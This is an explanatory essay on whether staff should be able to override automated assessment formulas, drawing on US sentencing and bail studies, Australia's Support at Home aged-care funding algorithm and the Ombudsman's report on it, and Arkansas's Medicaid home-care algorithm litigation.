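The bias is the average error. The spread, or standard deviation, is the typical distance of the errors from that average. Each error is the bias plus a personal slip, so its square is the bias squared, plus the slip squared, plus twice their product. The slips average zero, so the last term disappears when we average the squared errors.

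Suppose an insurer's software always pays $3,000 too little, while its assessors are right on average but differ from one another.

| Who sets the payment | Bias | Spread | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $3,000 too low | $0 | 9 million |
| Fairly consistent assessors | $0 | $2,000 | 4 million |
| Less consistent assessors | $0 | $4,000 | 16 million |

The software is perfectly consistent in every row of this comparison, but it is less accurate than the first group of assessors and more accurate than the second. Assessors and software are equally accurate when the assessors' spread is $3,000, the same size as the software's bias. An organisation can therefore gain consistency while losing accuracy, or the reverse.

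Claimants may rank the options differently from the statistician. If the less consistent assessors' errors follow a bell curve, only 23% of their payments fall more than $3,000 short, so about 77% of claimants receive more from them than from the software. Most claimants who know the software's bias would risk going to an assessor, and the insurer would pay out more as a result.

The insurer can remove a bias this regular more simply than with overrides, by adding $3,000 to every payment. Overrides become worth the noise they add when the software's error differs between claims in a way that an assessor can see, as with the roofer's price in a storm week.

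Averaging assessments reduces noise, whereas adding the same amount to each one does not. If individual assessments of a claim have a spread of $4,000, the average of four independent ones has a spread of $2,000. Kahneman makes this point in the interview about Google, which uses at least four independent assessments of each job candidate and so at least halves the typical error. He also expected averaging the judgments of twelve underwriters to eliminate noise, which slightly overstates the effect, because averaging twelve would cut the spread to just under a third of its original size. The bias would remain, and few agencies could send twelve nurses to assess Mrs Adler.

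Kahneman and colleagues regard freedom from noise as the key advantage of algorithms, but they still want managers to have authority to override them "in clear-cut cases". Overrides in such cases add little inconsistency, because most managers would make the same change.

Comparing errors doesn't show how much consistency is worth for its own sake. At a spread of exactly $3,000, the assessors and the software have equal mean squared errors, but someone might still prefer the software because it treats neighbours alike. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that scholars of public administration have found no objective way to balance equal treatment against attention to individual circumstances.

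### American judges after the guidelines became advisory

Federal judges in the United States have sentenced defendants under three arrangements: their own judgement, a binding rule, and a rule they may override. The rule is the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which Congress ordered in 1984. They set out a range for the sentence, in months, based on recorded facts about the offence and the defendant's criminal history. A judge works out the range from a table, so the guidelines resemble an automated assessment, though they need no software.

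Congress acted because sentences depended so heavily on the judge. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) mentions a 1974 study in which a defendant who got three years from one judge would have got twenty from another. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes another study, in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years.

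The binding guidelines reduced these differences but did not end them. Anderson, Kling and Stith, whose work Yang summarises, estimated that the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell by about a third, from 17% in 1986–87 to 11% in 1988–93. Judges still had choices to make because the guidelines set a range rather than a single number and allowed some departures.

In 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. In 2007 *Gall* required appeal courts to defer to judges who sentenced outside the range, and *Kimbrough* let judges depart from the range because they disagreed with the policy behind it. These rulings gave judges something close to free override, in the terms used for Mrs Adler's nurse.

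Yang linked more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges. Like the bail study, her comparison relies on the random assignment of cases, which gives judges in the same city similar caseloads. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) noted this too when it compared judges in 30 cities. Yang found that a judge one standard deviation harsher than average, which on a bell curve means harsher than about five in six colleagues, gave sentences 2.6 months longer than the average judge before *Booker* and 5.3 months longer after the 2007 decisions. On the same bell curve, the average gap between two randomly chosen judges would have grown from about three months to about six.

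Only some judges used their new freedom. In a study of ten Boston judges that Yang cites, some still sentenced below the range in about 16% of cases, as they had before 2005, while others raised their rate to as much as 53%. The published version of the article, Yang (2014), uses data on almost 400,000 defendants and also finds that the differences doubled. Judges appointed after *Booker* appeared less attached to the guidelines than those who had worked under the binding version. Similarly, if a claims agency starts to allow overrides, its experienced assessors may stay close to the software out of habit, and the full inconsistency might appear only as new staff replace them.

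Sentences could have become better or worse as they became less consistent, and nobody has an independent record of the right sentences to compare them with. In a 2010 survey, 75% of the judges said the advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory ones. Judges are hardly neutral about their own powers, but their answer is compatible with Yang's result, because they may have tailored sentences better to defendants while agreeing less with one another.

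It is also unclear whether the greater inconsistency brought more bias. The Sentencing Commission reported wider racial gaps after *Booker*, but Yang cites other researchers who found no significant change in racial disparities in sentence length. Yang also cites some who attributed the recent increase in disparities mainly to mandatory minimum sentences, which judges cannot override.

### How differences between judges can become differences between races

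Differences between decision-makers can still turn into differences between groups, as they did in Kentucky bail decisions. Court officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 and told the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score, about 90% of cases. Judges could override this by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

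Judges often overrode the recommendation. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Instead, the rate rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%.

An earlier draft of Albright's paper, Albright (2024), compared the effect on Black and white defendants. Before the law, judges released low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail at similar rates in both groups. Afterwards, white defendants in this range were 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be released this way. Albright estimated that, after accounting for defendants' exact scores, the recommendation raised the chance of such a release by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The gap across all defendants was 9.3 points. If every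 judge had followed the recommendation, it would still have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

Albright's analysis suggests that the racial gap arose mostly because judges with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less for all defendants, rather than because individual judges overrode it more for Black defendants than for white ones. When the calculation allows each judge to have a different general response to the law, the gap shrinks by 75%, and what remains is too small to distinguish from chance. Megan Stevenson, who had studied the same reform, gave a different account to The Intercept, saying that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one.

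In a made-up example, two judges each hear 1,000 cases in which the recommendation is release. The first works in a county where 5% of defendants are Black and follows the recommendation 60% of the time for both races. The second works in a county where 40% are Black and follows it 40% of the time for both races. Together they release 190 of 450 Black defendants, or 42%, and 810 of 1,550 white defendants, or 52%. Neither judge treats the races differently, but the statewide release rates differ by 10 points.

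It is unclear why the judges responded differently. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give elected judges less political cover in racially mixed places. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether the county is rural, so the relevant difference may be between rural and urban counties. The main text of the 2025 version also omits the racial comparison, which is a reason to treat the exact figures as provisional.

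This can happen at any agency whose assessors cover different areas. If nurses in one city readily override assessments upwards, nurses in another almost never do, and the two cities have different mixes of people, the agency will have a gap between groups that checking each nurse's decisions separately would not reveal.

### Whether a ban on overrides secures consistency

If an agency forbade overrides because of these figures, every claimant with the same recorded answers would get the same result. But assessors could still differ over which answers to record.

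Suppose three honest nurses assess Mrs Adler using software that adds up correctly and that none of them can override. The first records what the scheme's designers would have expected, and Mrs Adler gets 7 points and 6 hours. The second watches her climb slowly into the bath and decides that she can manage alone, which removes 4 points and leaves her with 3 points and 3 hours. The third thinks that a daughter who drops in for ten minutes isn't a regular carer, so the 5-point deduction doesn't apply and Mrs Adler gets 11 hours.

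Cut-offs make such disagreements matter more. Mrs Adler has five scored answers, and changing any one of them except dressing, which is worth 2 points, would move her into another band and change her hours. If two nurses agree on each answer 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will award her different hours about 18% of the time. The two assessors who overrode 2% and 12% of results would treat a claim differently less often than that.

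Studies of real assessments suggest that 95% may be optimistic for some questions. In *Reliability of the interRAI Suite of Assessment Instruments*, Hirdes and colleagues (2008) had pairs of trained assessors separately examine 783 people in 12 countries, using forms designed for home care, nursing homes and similar services. They measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 if two assessors agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The average for questions that appeared on more than one form was 0.75, which researchers conventionally regard as substantial. For a yes-or-no question that each assessor answers "yes" half the time, a kappa of 0.75 means they agree on 87.5% of people.

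*The Barthel ADL Index* (Collin, Wade and colleagues, 1988), an older and much smaller study, tested a 20-point scale of everyday abilities on 25 patients. It compared the patients' own reports, a nurse's report and tests by two skilled observers. The totals were close, and most disagreements were minor and concerned the middle grades, where a person can partly do something. Collin and colleagues concluded that a difference of 4 points probably reflected a real difference. If a scheme changes someone's hours because of a 1 or 2 point difference on such a scale, the change may reflect who did the assessment.

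Assessors would honestly disagree with or without a ban on overrides. But a ban also tempts those who think a result is wrong to slant the answers, much as the loan officers studied by Berg and colleagues reran applications until they passed.

Colombia had the same problem on a national scale. Interviewers recorded facts about each household, a formula turned them into a poverty score, and households below a cut-off qualified for the government's social programmes. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, counted how many households had each score. If nobody interferes, the count should change gradually from one score to the next. It did at first, but after local officials received the formula, a sharp break appeared exactly at the cut-off, with too many households on the eligible side. The break was larger in municipalities with more competitive mayoral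 elections, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes.

A nurse who wants to help Mrs Adler has a better motive than a mayor who wants to be re-elected, but once she knows how the points work, she has the same opportunity to shade the answers. An agency can make shading harder by locking the answers before the assessor sees the result, as Australia's home-care scheme does, although an experienced nurse may be able to work out the total in her head. Keeping the formula secret would make shading harder still, but it would also prevent Mrs Adler from checking why she got 6 hours.

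Discretion can move to another person as well as to another step. Yang found in a 2014 article that prosecutors appeared to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences selectively, depending on which judge had the case. The judge cannot go below the minimum, so a prosecutor who expects a lenient judge can rule out a shorter sentence by choosing such a charge. Yang warns that proposals to reduce disparities by restricting judges may overlook how much prosecutors contribute to those disparities. In a claims scheme, the equivalent might be a doctor who words a medical report to produce the score she thinks her patient deserves.

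If one nurse shades 2% of her forms and another shades 12%, claimants face the same 13.5% chance of different treatment as they did with overrides, though the agency's override rate is zero. The extra help goes only to people whose nurse is willing to falsify a record. An override at least keeps the true answers on file, with the reason for departing from them. Shading leaves a false record that Mrs Adler has no family carer, so anyone who later uses the agency's data to improve the points table will learn something false about people like her.

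A noise audit based on written case files would miss all of this, because every participant would start from the same recorded facts. To find out whether banning overrides makes awards more consistent, an agency would have to send two nurses separately to the same people and compare the final hours, once with the power to override and once without it.

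## Australia's home-care assessments: a system its assessors cannot override

Australia's national home-care programme, Support at Home, began in November 2025. It uses software to decide how much help an older person gets, and the assessor who collected the person's answers cannot change the result. The programme pays for services such as cleaning, cooking and physiotherapy so that people can stay out of residential care. On 30 June 2026 more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were still waiting for their approved level of help, according to *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, HeadTopics' summary of a story by the broadcaster ABC.

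The government pays outside organisations to carry out the assessments. In December 2024 it awarded them five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. An assessor from one of these organisations interviews the claimant and enters the answers in a digital form, the *Integrated Assessment Tool*. An *assessment delegate*, who holds the legal power to decide, then approves the services and the level of funding. In Mrs Adler's case, the nurse would be the assessor and the official who signed would be the delegate. Neither could give her a higher level of funding than the software does.

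### From answers to a funding level

The tool includes 11 clinically validated tests, and the assessor uses those that suit the claimant. The trial version had tests of memory, mobility, depression and incontinence, among others. An algorithm uses the answers to assign the claimant to one of eight funding levels or a more basic programme, or to find them ineligible for ongoing help at home. The calculation has three layers, according to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information.

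1. *Functional ability* is what the person can do for herself.
2. *Met need* is how far she already gets the help she needs.
3. *Compounding factors* are circumstances that make her case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and similar help.

Mrs Adler's fictional form crudely covers functional ability and met need, but not compounding factors. In the real system, a daughter's daily visits would presumably lower the assessed unmet need even if she were leaving in six weeks, unless another answer recorded this.

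In October 2025 a department official wrote in an email that the Aged Care Rules, the regulations that delegates must follow, set out functional ability and met need but not the equations for compounding factors. These are *regression equations*, formulas whose weights are fitted to data. A claimant who read the Rules could therefore follow part of the calculation but not work out her own level.

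A good test of the algorithm would record what care people received after their assessments and check whether people with different needs did well on it. The Hindustan Times article *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports no public evidence that anyone has done this. Instead, experts estimated from assessment answers how much support people would need. That method isn't necessarily bad, as Goldberg's models of clinicians showed, but a formula built on experts' estimates repeats any mistake the experts shared, such as giving too little weight to confusion in someone who is physically fit.

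The article also argues that the error rates of the 11 tests compound when the software combines them, but this depends on how it combines them. If it adds up 11 scores that have independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error in the total is √11, or about 3.3, times the error in one score. The total's range is 11 times as wide, so the total is proportionately more precise than any single test. If the software instead applies a series of cut-offs, one wrong answer can put the claimant on the wrong branch, and each extra cut-off adds another chance of this.

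### What an error of one level costs

The lowest level is worth $10,731 a year and the highest $78,106, in Australian dollars. (The Hindustan Times article labels the larger amounts as US dollars, evidently by mistake.) An error of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by between $5,300 and $20,000 a year, depending on the level. The average gap between neighbouring levels is about $9,600, nearly the full value of level 1.

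Being placed one level too low takes away a larger share of a person's funding near the bottom of the scale. The smallest gap between adjacent levels is about $5,300, so somebody who needs level 2 but gets level 1 loses at least a third of her funding, while somebody who needs level 8 but gets level 7 loses at most about a quarter.

The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes the case of the petitioner's partner, who has a brain tumour and had been on level 3 of 4 in the old programme. A reassessment under Support at Home put the partner on level 3 of 8, which the petitioner calls a fraction of the earlier support. The couple live on a pension of $900 a fortnight and expect to give up the physiotherapy that keeps the partner walking. This is one side of one case, but it illustrates what a lower level can mean for a household that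 cannot pay for the lost support itself.

### A second algorithm for the queue

A separate algorithm puts each Support at Home claimant in a priority category, which affects how long they wait for funding. Assessors cannot change this result either. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, a French article, describes a complaint by the family of a mother with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite considerable needs. According to The Weekly Source (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care reported that people with higher needs often wait 9 to 12 months for services to start, and that long waits can lead to avoidable decline, hospital stays and early entry into residential care.

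HeadTopics reports that more than 6,400 older people died while waiting for Support at Home funding, based on data from earlier in 2026. Some of them would have died in that time however much help they received, so the figure does not measure how many deaths the wait caused.

If Mrs Adler's nurse could raise her funding but not her priority, Mrs Adler might wait most of a year for the extra hours. But if places become available at a fixed rate, moving one person up the queue makes everyone she passes wait a little longer.

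### When assessors lost the override

Accounts of when Australia removed the override differ by almost 18 months. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate committee heard, at a hearing with department officials, that the decision came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which the government delivered in May 2024. Assessors did not get the final instructions until 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began.

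Both dates can be right, because the first is when the policy was decided and the second is when it reached the people it affected. Ministers normally settle this kind of policy before a budget, so the decision probably came from the government rather than from the officials who wrote the manual. But the evidence for the date is stronger than the evidence for who made the decision.

The department's papers show that its staff were still working through the consequences in October 2025. On 14 October officials exchanged points about overrides, including one that delegates must classify people according to the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. On 19 October an official commenting on a list of example scenarios wrote that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue", which seems to mean that someone would have lacked the legal power to carry them out. The department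 blacked out most of the exchange before releasing it, so the scenarios remain secret.

The new manual allowed overrides in only two situations. Assessors could recommend a short-term programme, such as restorative care, end-of-life care or care after a hospital stay, or recommend residential care if they were not also recommending ongoing help at home. They could not move a person from level 3 to level 4.

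The department's message about the manual said that it would "clarify" when assessors could override. Its talking points for phone calls to the assessment organisations said that the circumstances were "now limited", and its list of expected questions included "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The talking points and the expected question fit better than "clarify" does with the Senate evidence that assessors had been able to override and lost that ability. If the circumstances were "now limited", earlier guidance must have left assessors more room.

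The petition adds that, according to released emails, the department warned Aged Care Minister Sam Rae three days before the launch that assessors would have no power to override the system. If it did, the government could still have made that decision in 2024, because a department can remind a minister what a policy will do long after the government has adopted it.

### The legal ground

Delegates decide funding levels under section 78 of the Aged Care Act, which requires them to follow the Rules. Section 81-10 of the Rules sets out criteria for each level. The department holds that these criteria are exhaustive, so a delegate who gave level 4 to somebody who met the criteria for level 3 would exceed her powers, however good her reasons.

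On this reading, the law entitles the claimant to whatever result the form produces. That explains why a delegate could not lawfully raise a level, but it doesn't justify writing the Rules that way, since the government could have included a power to depart from the result. In its papers, the department explains whether assessors may override the result much more fully than why they may not.

The software still had an override function, but assessors had no authority to use it for an ongoing funding level. If an assessor used it, the software prompted her for a reason, and the department planned to monitor how often each organisation's assessors used it. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach" to uses outside the guidance, but it would raise them as part of managing the organisations' contracts. This gave employers a reason to discourage assessors from using the function.

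The department told staff that a claimant who disagreed with the result could ask for a reconsideration, and it said the same when the assessor or the delegate disagreed. A nurse who thinks the result is wrong must therefore rely on the claimant to challenge it. If section 81-10 is as strict as the department believes, it presumably also binds the official who handles the challenge. That official could correct wrong answers in the assessment, but could award only the level that the corrected answers produce.

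### What the consultants reviewed

The department often cites its trial in support of the algorithm. The trial began in April 2023, lasted three months and collected 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for completeness, reliability, validity and risk of bias, but it did not review the models the department was building from the data.

Taylor Fry expected the department to test those models substantially before using them, and the results to inform how far a human would keep final responsibility for funding. Its opinion was mainly about a classification that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining anyone's funding. It considered this a prudent first step. It said that examining whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker was "out of scope".

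The review therefore does not support removing the override, and was not intended to. It may be good evidence that the department had usable data, but Taylor Fry advised the department to validate the data further and not to rely on the firm's opinion alone.

Despite its size, the trial tested some parts of the form on relatively few people. Assessors used each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale with fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people. The consultants thought this was probably because few participants met the conditions for those tests, in which case the form worked as it should. But assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, and the department had to write to them to stress the tests' importance. Those tests should detect needs such as Mrs Adler's suspected confusion.

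More than 200,000 assessments followed the trial in 2024–25, and the department says they informed changes to the algorithm. These assessments may have improved the software, but if the Senate evidence about the date is correct, the government decided to remove the override before any of them took place, so they cannot have been the reason for letting the software make the final decision.

### Equal treatment and limited money

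The department defends the ban on overrides by arguing that people with similar characteristics and needs should get the same funding. The noise audits and the study of American sentencing give this argument weight, especially in a programme with hundreds of thousands of claimants and many assessment organisations. But assessors can still differ in how they record answers, or slant them.

The department applied the same reasoning to First Nations people. In its prepared answers, it ruled out overrides for them and recommended culturally appropriate tests within the tool. One such test, the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, was among the cognition tests that assessors had rarely used in the first half of the trial.

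The department's other reason is money. It has described aged-care funding as limited and a standard method as a way to share it fairly. As a rough estimate, if assessors had raised 10% of the 390,000 people with ongoing packages by one level, at the average gap of $9,600 between levels, it would have cost about $375 million a year. That is slightly under 1% of the total aged-care budget, which Rae puts at $44 billion. The real cost could be lower if most people are on the lower levels and the gaps there are smaller, or far higher if assessors began granting an extra level to anyone as a favour.

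Rebekha Sharkie, a Centre Alliance MP, told the House that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year. She cited the industry body Ageing Australia, which estimated that providers could have served another 30,000 people. Rae replied that providers had been slower than expected to meet demand. Sharkie's figures would mean that the government had money for some overrides. But if Rae is right, people moved to higher levels could not have spent their larger budgets, because no workers were available.

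### What assessors might know better

Critics of the ban on overrides include Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the tool and said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. The Hindustan Times article says that the government removed the override against expert advice. It also says that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, particularly for people with cognitive, safety or complex needs.

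If the algorithm gives too little to everyone with dementia, changing the formula would be a better remedy than overrides. The argument for overrides is stronger for people whose circumstances the form does not capture. The critics' evidence does not separate these two problems, and most of the complaints may be about the first.

An override also depends on what the assessor has found out about the claimant. In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026), two experienced former assessors describe poor training, corner-cutting and unrealistic expectations about how many people they could assess. Assessments were moving to phone or video. One in four people never meet their assessor, according to *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable* (Weisenberger, 2026), an article reposted on a political blog. An assessor on the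 phone can hear that the claimant's daughter is moving abroad, but can't see an empty fridge or watch the claimant struggle out of a chair.

Hurried assessments are a problem for both supporters and opponents of an override. Rushed assessors have less local knowledge to justify overriding the algorithm, but the algorithm also calculates funding from their answers. The department itself says the system relies on assessors to use clinical judgement when they complete the form. If their judgement is not good enough to question the result, the answers used to calculate it may also be unreliable.

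### Why reviewed cases are not a random sample

About 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment by the time of the Hindustan Times article. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that review requests rose nearly sixfold. Requests for information and advocacy from the Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps older people make complaints, rose by 50%. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints by April 2026.

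These figures are a good reason to investigate, but they cannot show how often the software is wrong. People ask for a review if they think their funding is too low, know they can challenge it, and have the energy or family support to do so. People whose funding level is too high have no reason to complain, and somebody with dementia who lives alone may get too little and never realise it. Requests can also rise because more people have received decisions, or because a television programme has publicised the problem.

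The share of reviews that find a mistake would be no better as a measure of error. The table shows two invented situations in which the software has classified 100,000 people and every review reaches the right answer.

| | If 2% get too little | If 10% get too little |
|---|---|---|
| People with too little funding | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of them who ask for a review | 25% | 5% |
| Reviews that find a mistake | 500 | 500 |
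| Other people who ask for a review | 300 | 300 |
| Total reviews | 800 | 800 |
| Share of reviews that find a mistake | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The review figures are the same in both situations, although the software makes five times as many mistakes in one as in the other. In both, fewer than 1% of people ask for a review, and most reviews find an error. To tell the two situations apart, the government would need clinicians to assess a random sample of claimants, including people who never complained, without seeing the software's result. Until someone does this, the software's error rate is unknown, so nobody can apply the break-even condition to Support at Home.

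### Partial remedies in 2026

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, announced an inquiry. HelloCare pointed out that he was examining complaints, not the algorithm itself, and critics thought this distinction close to absurd. The country's Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the inquiry and called human oversight, transparency and review essential for decisions of this kind (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

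A change in mid-June helped people in what HelloCare (2026) called "genuinely absurd situations", but assessors still had no override. Making a finished assessment easier to edit doesn't give them one either, because it only helps correct inputs.

In July the government announced an escalation route that lets assessors refer doubtful results to the department. Its value depends on whether the department's staff can set a different level or only check and correct the answers. If they can set a different level, the government must have found a way around section 81-10.

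A bill to restore human oversight also went to the Senate. In June, HelloCare thought its chances depended on the crossbench, the senators outside the government and the main opposition. The petition, which started later, says that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, where it must also pass. A petition is a weak source for a bill's status, but its account is consistent with a Senate committee still asking the government to change the law in late November 2026. The committee would probably not have done so if the bill had taken effect.

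### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that a reasonable person would lack confidence in its fairness and consistency. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he also said the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of its own legal framework. The October 2025 emails help explain that criticism, since they show that less than two weeks before the launch, officials were discussing who had authority to do what.

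The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or establish how often people received a wrong one, as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) makes clear. Orange City Life's article, however, reports him as saying that many of the outcomes were inappropriate. He may well have seen many such outcomes because he was investigating complaints, but we can't infer the error rate from them or from the 800 reviews.

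The ombudsman's findings about the evidence behind the system are more damaging. The department had cited its trials and consultations as if they concerned the current tool and its rules. They had concerned earlier versions and earlier legislation, and there had been no meaningful consultation on the current model, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian. The department had also failed to check that all assessors had the clinical qualifications their contracts required and, according to SocialMag, made too little use of complaints to find faults.

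Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" unless the department explained it better. A year earlier, the official who wrote about the equations had said that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because regression equations are among the easier models to inspect, but only for people who have them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report, and the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

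He judged the system against the lessons of Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts and had devastating results. The department had not followed two of the recommendations made by the royal commission on that scheme. One was to provide plain-language explanations, publish algorithms and give people a way to seek review. The other was to have a body audit automated decisions.

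One of his ten recommendations was a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Several news reports say he wanted assessors to have this power, but EconoTimes specifies delegates. The difference matters because a delegate may know only what is on the form.

"Best interests" is also a wide ground. More help is in almost any frail person's interests, so a delegate who applied it literally could raise nearly every award. The clinical ground is narrower, though two clinicians may still disagree about what is appropriate.

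### Decisions still to come

The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to its escalation process for complex cases. Ten days before the report, the government had announced another way to review results in exceptional circumstances. HeadTopics says this is already in place, but EconoTimes reports that it should begin in January 2027. The later date is more likely to be right for claimants, who cannot use the review until it opens.

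A Senate committee went further in November, making 19 recommendations in its interim report, including an immediate change in the law so that clinicians can override the algorithms at the point of assessment. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) lists the override among the main recommendations, along with a review of what older people pay towards their own care. Recipients pay between 5% and 80% of the cost of some services, and the committee was concerned that this puts people off seeking help. If it does, some people may use less care than their level allows, and anyone looking only at spending might wrongly conclude that the software had given them too much.

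The committee's chair, Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne, accused the government of rationing care. Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokesperson, said the report supported her party's view that an algorithm should never have the final say. Labor's senators declined to comment until the final report, so the proposal has support from several parties but not from the governing party. The senators who support it argued that the tools often underestimate need. Many witnesses had told them so, but inquiry witnesses, like people who ask for reviews, are not a random sample.

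The committee has extended its inquiry to November 2027. The government has promised to publish the findings of an independent review of both the funding and the priority algorithms before then, in the first half of 2027. That review could include the clinical test that the Ombudsman did not carry out. It would be most useful if it also recorded what assessors thought of each result, to show whether they can tell which results are wrong.

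### Computer-generated budgets for disabled people

Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities, is moving towards computer-guided planning tools, and that many people fear "robo-planning". As in home care, a person assesses the participant's needs and software then sets the budget. Disability budgets may be harder to standardise, because one participant needs a wheelchair and help at university while another needs someone in the house all night. A small error could also affect a young person for decades. The scheme has not yet gone as far as Support at Home, so the government can still decide whether planners may depart from the computer's budget before the decision affects thousands of people.

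## Insurance and benefit claims elsewhere: overrides removed, discouraged or unused

The rules give Australia's home-care assessors no power to raise a funding level. Arkansas took a similar power away from its nurses almost ten years earlier. In other schemes, staff formally kept the power but hardly ever used it, or reportedly faced discipline if they did.

### Arkansas takes the decision away from its nurses

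Arkansas pays for home care for frail older people and disabled adults through Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. *ARChoices*, a guide by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who sued the state over its algorithm, describes how the method of setting hours of care changed. Until 2013, a state nurse visited, asked about 30 questions and decided the hours. Nurses then used a form with more than 280 questions but still decided the hours. From 2016, they asked the same questions, but an algorithm sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

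For about three years, the state had both a long standard form and the nurses' own decisions. It could have run the algorithm on those forms and had someone examine the cases where the algorithm and the nurses disagreed most. According to Legal Aid, the department later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind the hours for each group.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had received 56 hours of care a week. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers into a computer and told her that she would get 32. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes how Dobbs pleaded with the assessor, who seemed to understand the result no better than she did. Her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, recalled nurses telling people, "It's not me; it's the computer."

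A department review in May 2016 found that 47% of the people in the programme, or about 4,000, had lost hours. Officials said a substantial share had gained, but published no figures on the size of the gains or losses. They defended the change by saying that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism. Recipients replied that the state had no evidence of this. Nurses probably disagreed with one another, as people in most noise audits do, but running one would have been a cheap way to find out by how much.

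The litigation also revealed faults in the software. The vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes, which reduced the hours of about 19% of recipients, and had miscoded cerebral palsy for hundreds of people. Brant Fries, a researcher who helped develop the tool, worked out the correct group for one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, during a court hearing, and the state's lawyer had to admit that the computer had used the wrong calculation. Jacobs was 90, bedridden and fed through a tube, and the state had cut her hours from 46 to 35, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). The vendor accepts that the cerebral palsy coding was an error, but Fries disputes that leaving out diabetes was one, because New York uses the same version.

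If allowed to override the result, a nurse could have helped Jacobs without finding the faulty code, just by noticing that Jacobs had lost 11 hours despite being no better than the year before. The hotline workers in Allegheny County did something similar when they investigated families whose scores were wrongly low. Arkansas's nurses saw the patients too, but could not act on what they saw. Fries told Lecher that he advises governments to give humans some room to adjust the results, and that Arkansas did not listen.

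Appeals did little to make up for this. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, 9 won, mostly Legal Aid clients who argued on procedural grounds. Idaho had earlier introduced a formula that cut some disabled people's budgets by as much as 42%, and refused to disclose it because it was a trade secret. A civil-liberties lawyer there said the officials who heard appeals felt they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question the formula's results.

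### What the Arkansas courts decided

The recipients won most of their court cases, but on narrower grounds than a right to a nurse's judgement. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had not given people adequate notice of how it now set their hours. The state improved its notices and went back to using the algorithm.

Seven recipients then sued in a state court. They alleged that the switch had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Justia's summary of an early appeal that they won. In May 2018 Judge Griffen ruled that the department had adopted the algorithm without properly telling the public what was changing, and he barred its use statewide until the department did so. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* reports that a letter had told participants they would continue to receive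 "the same services".

Officials said the ruling left them unable to enrol anyone, because they had no other method of setting hours. They also argued that the federal government required the algorithm. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' own account, *Court ordered information*, is less definite. It says federal officials approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use "an objective tool". A state could use such a tool and still let a nurse override it for a stated reason.

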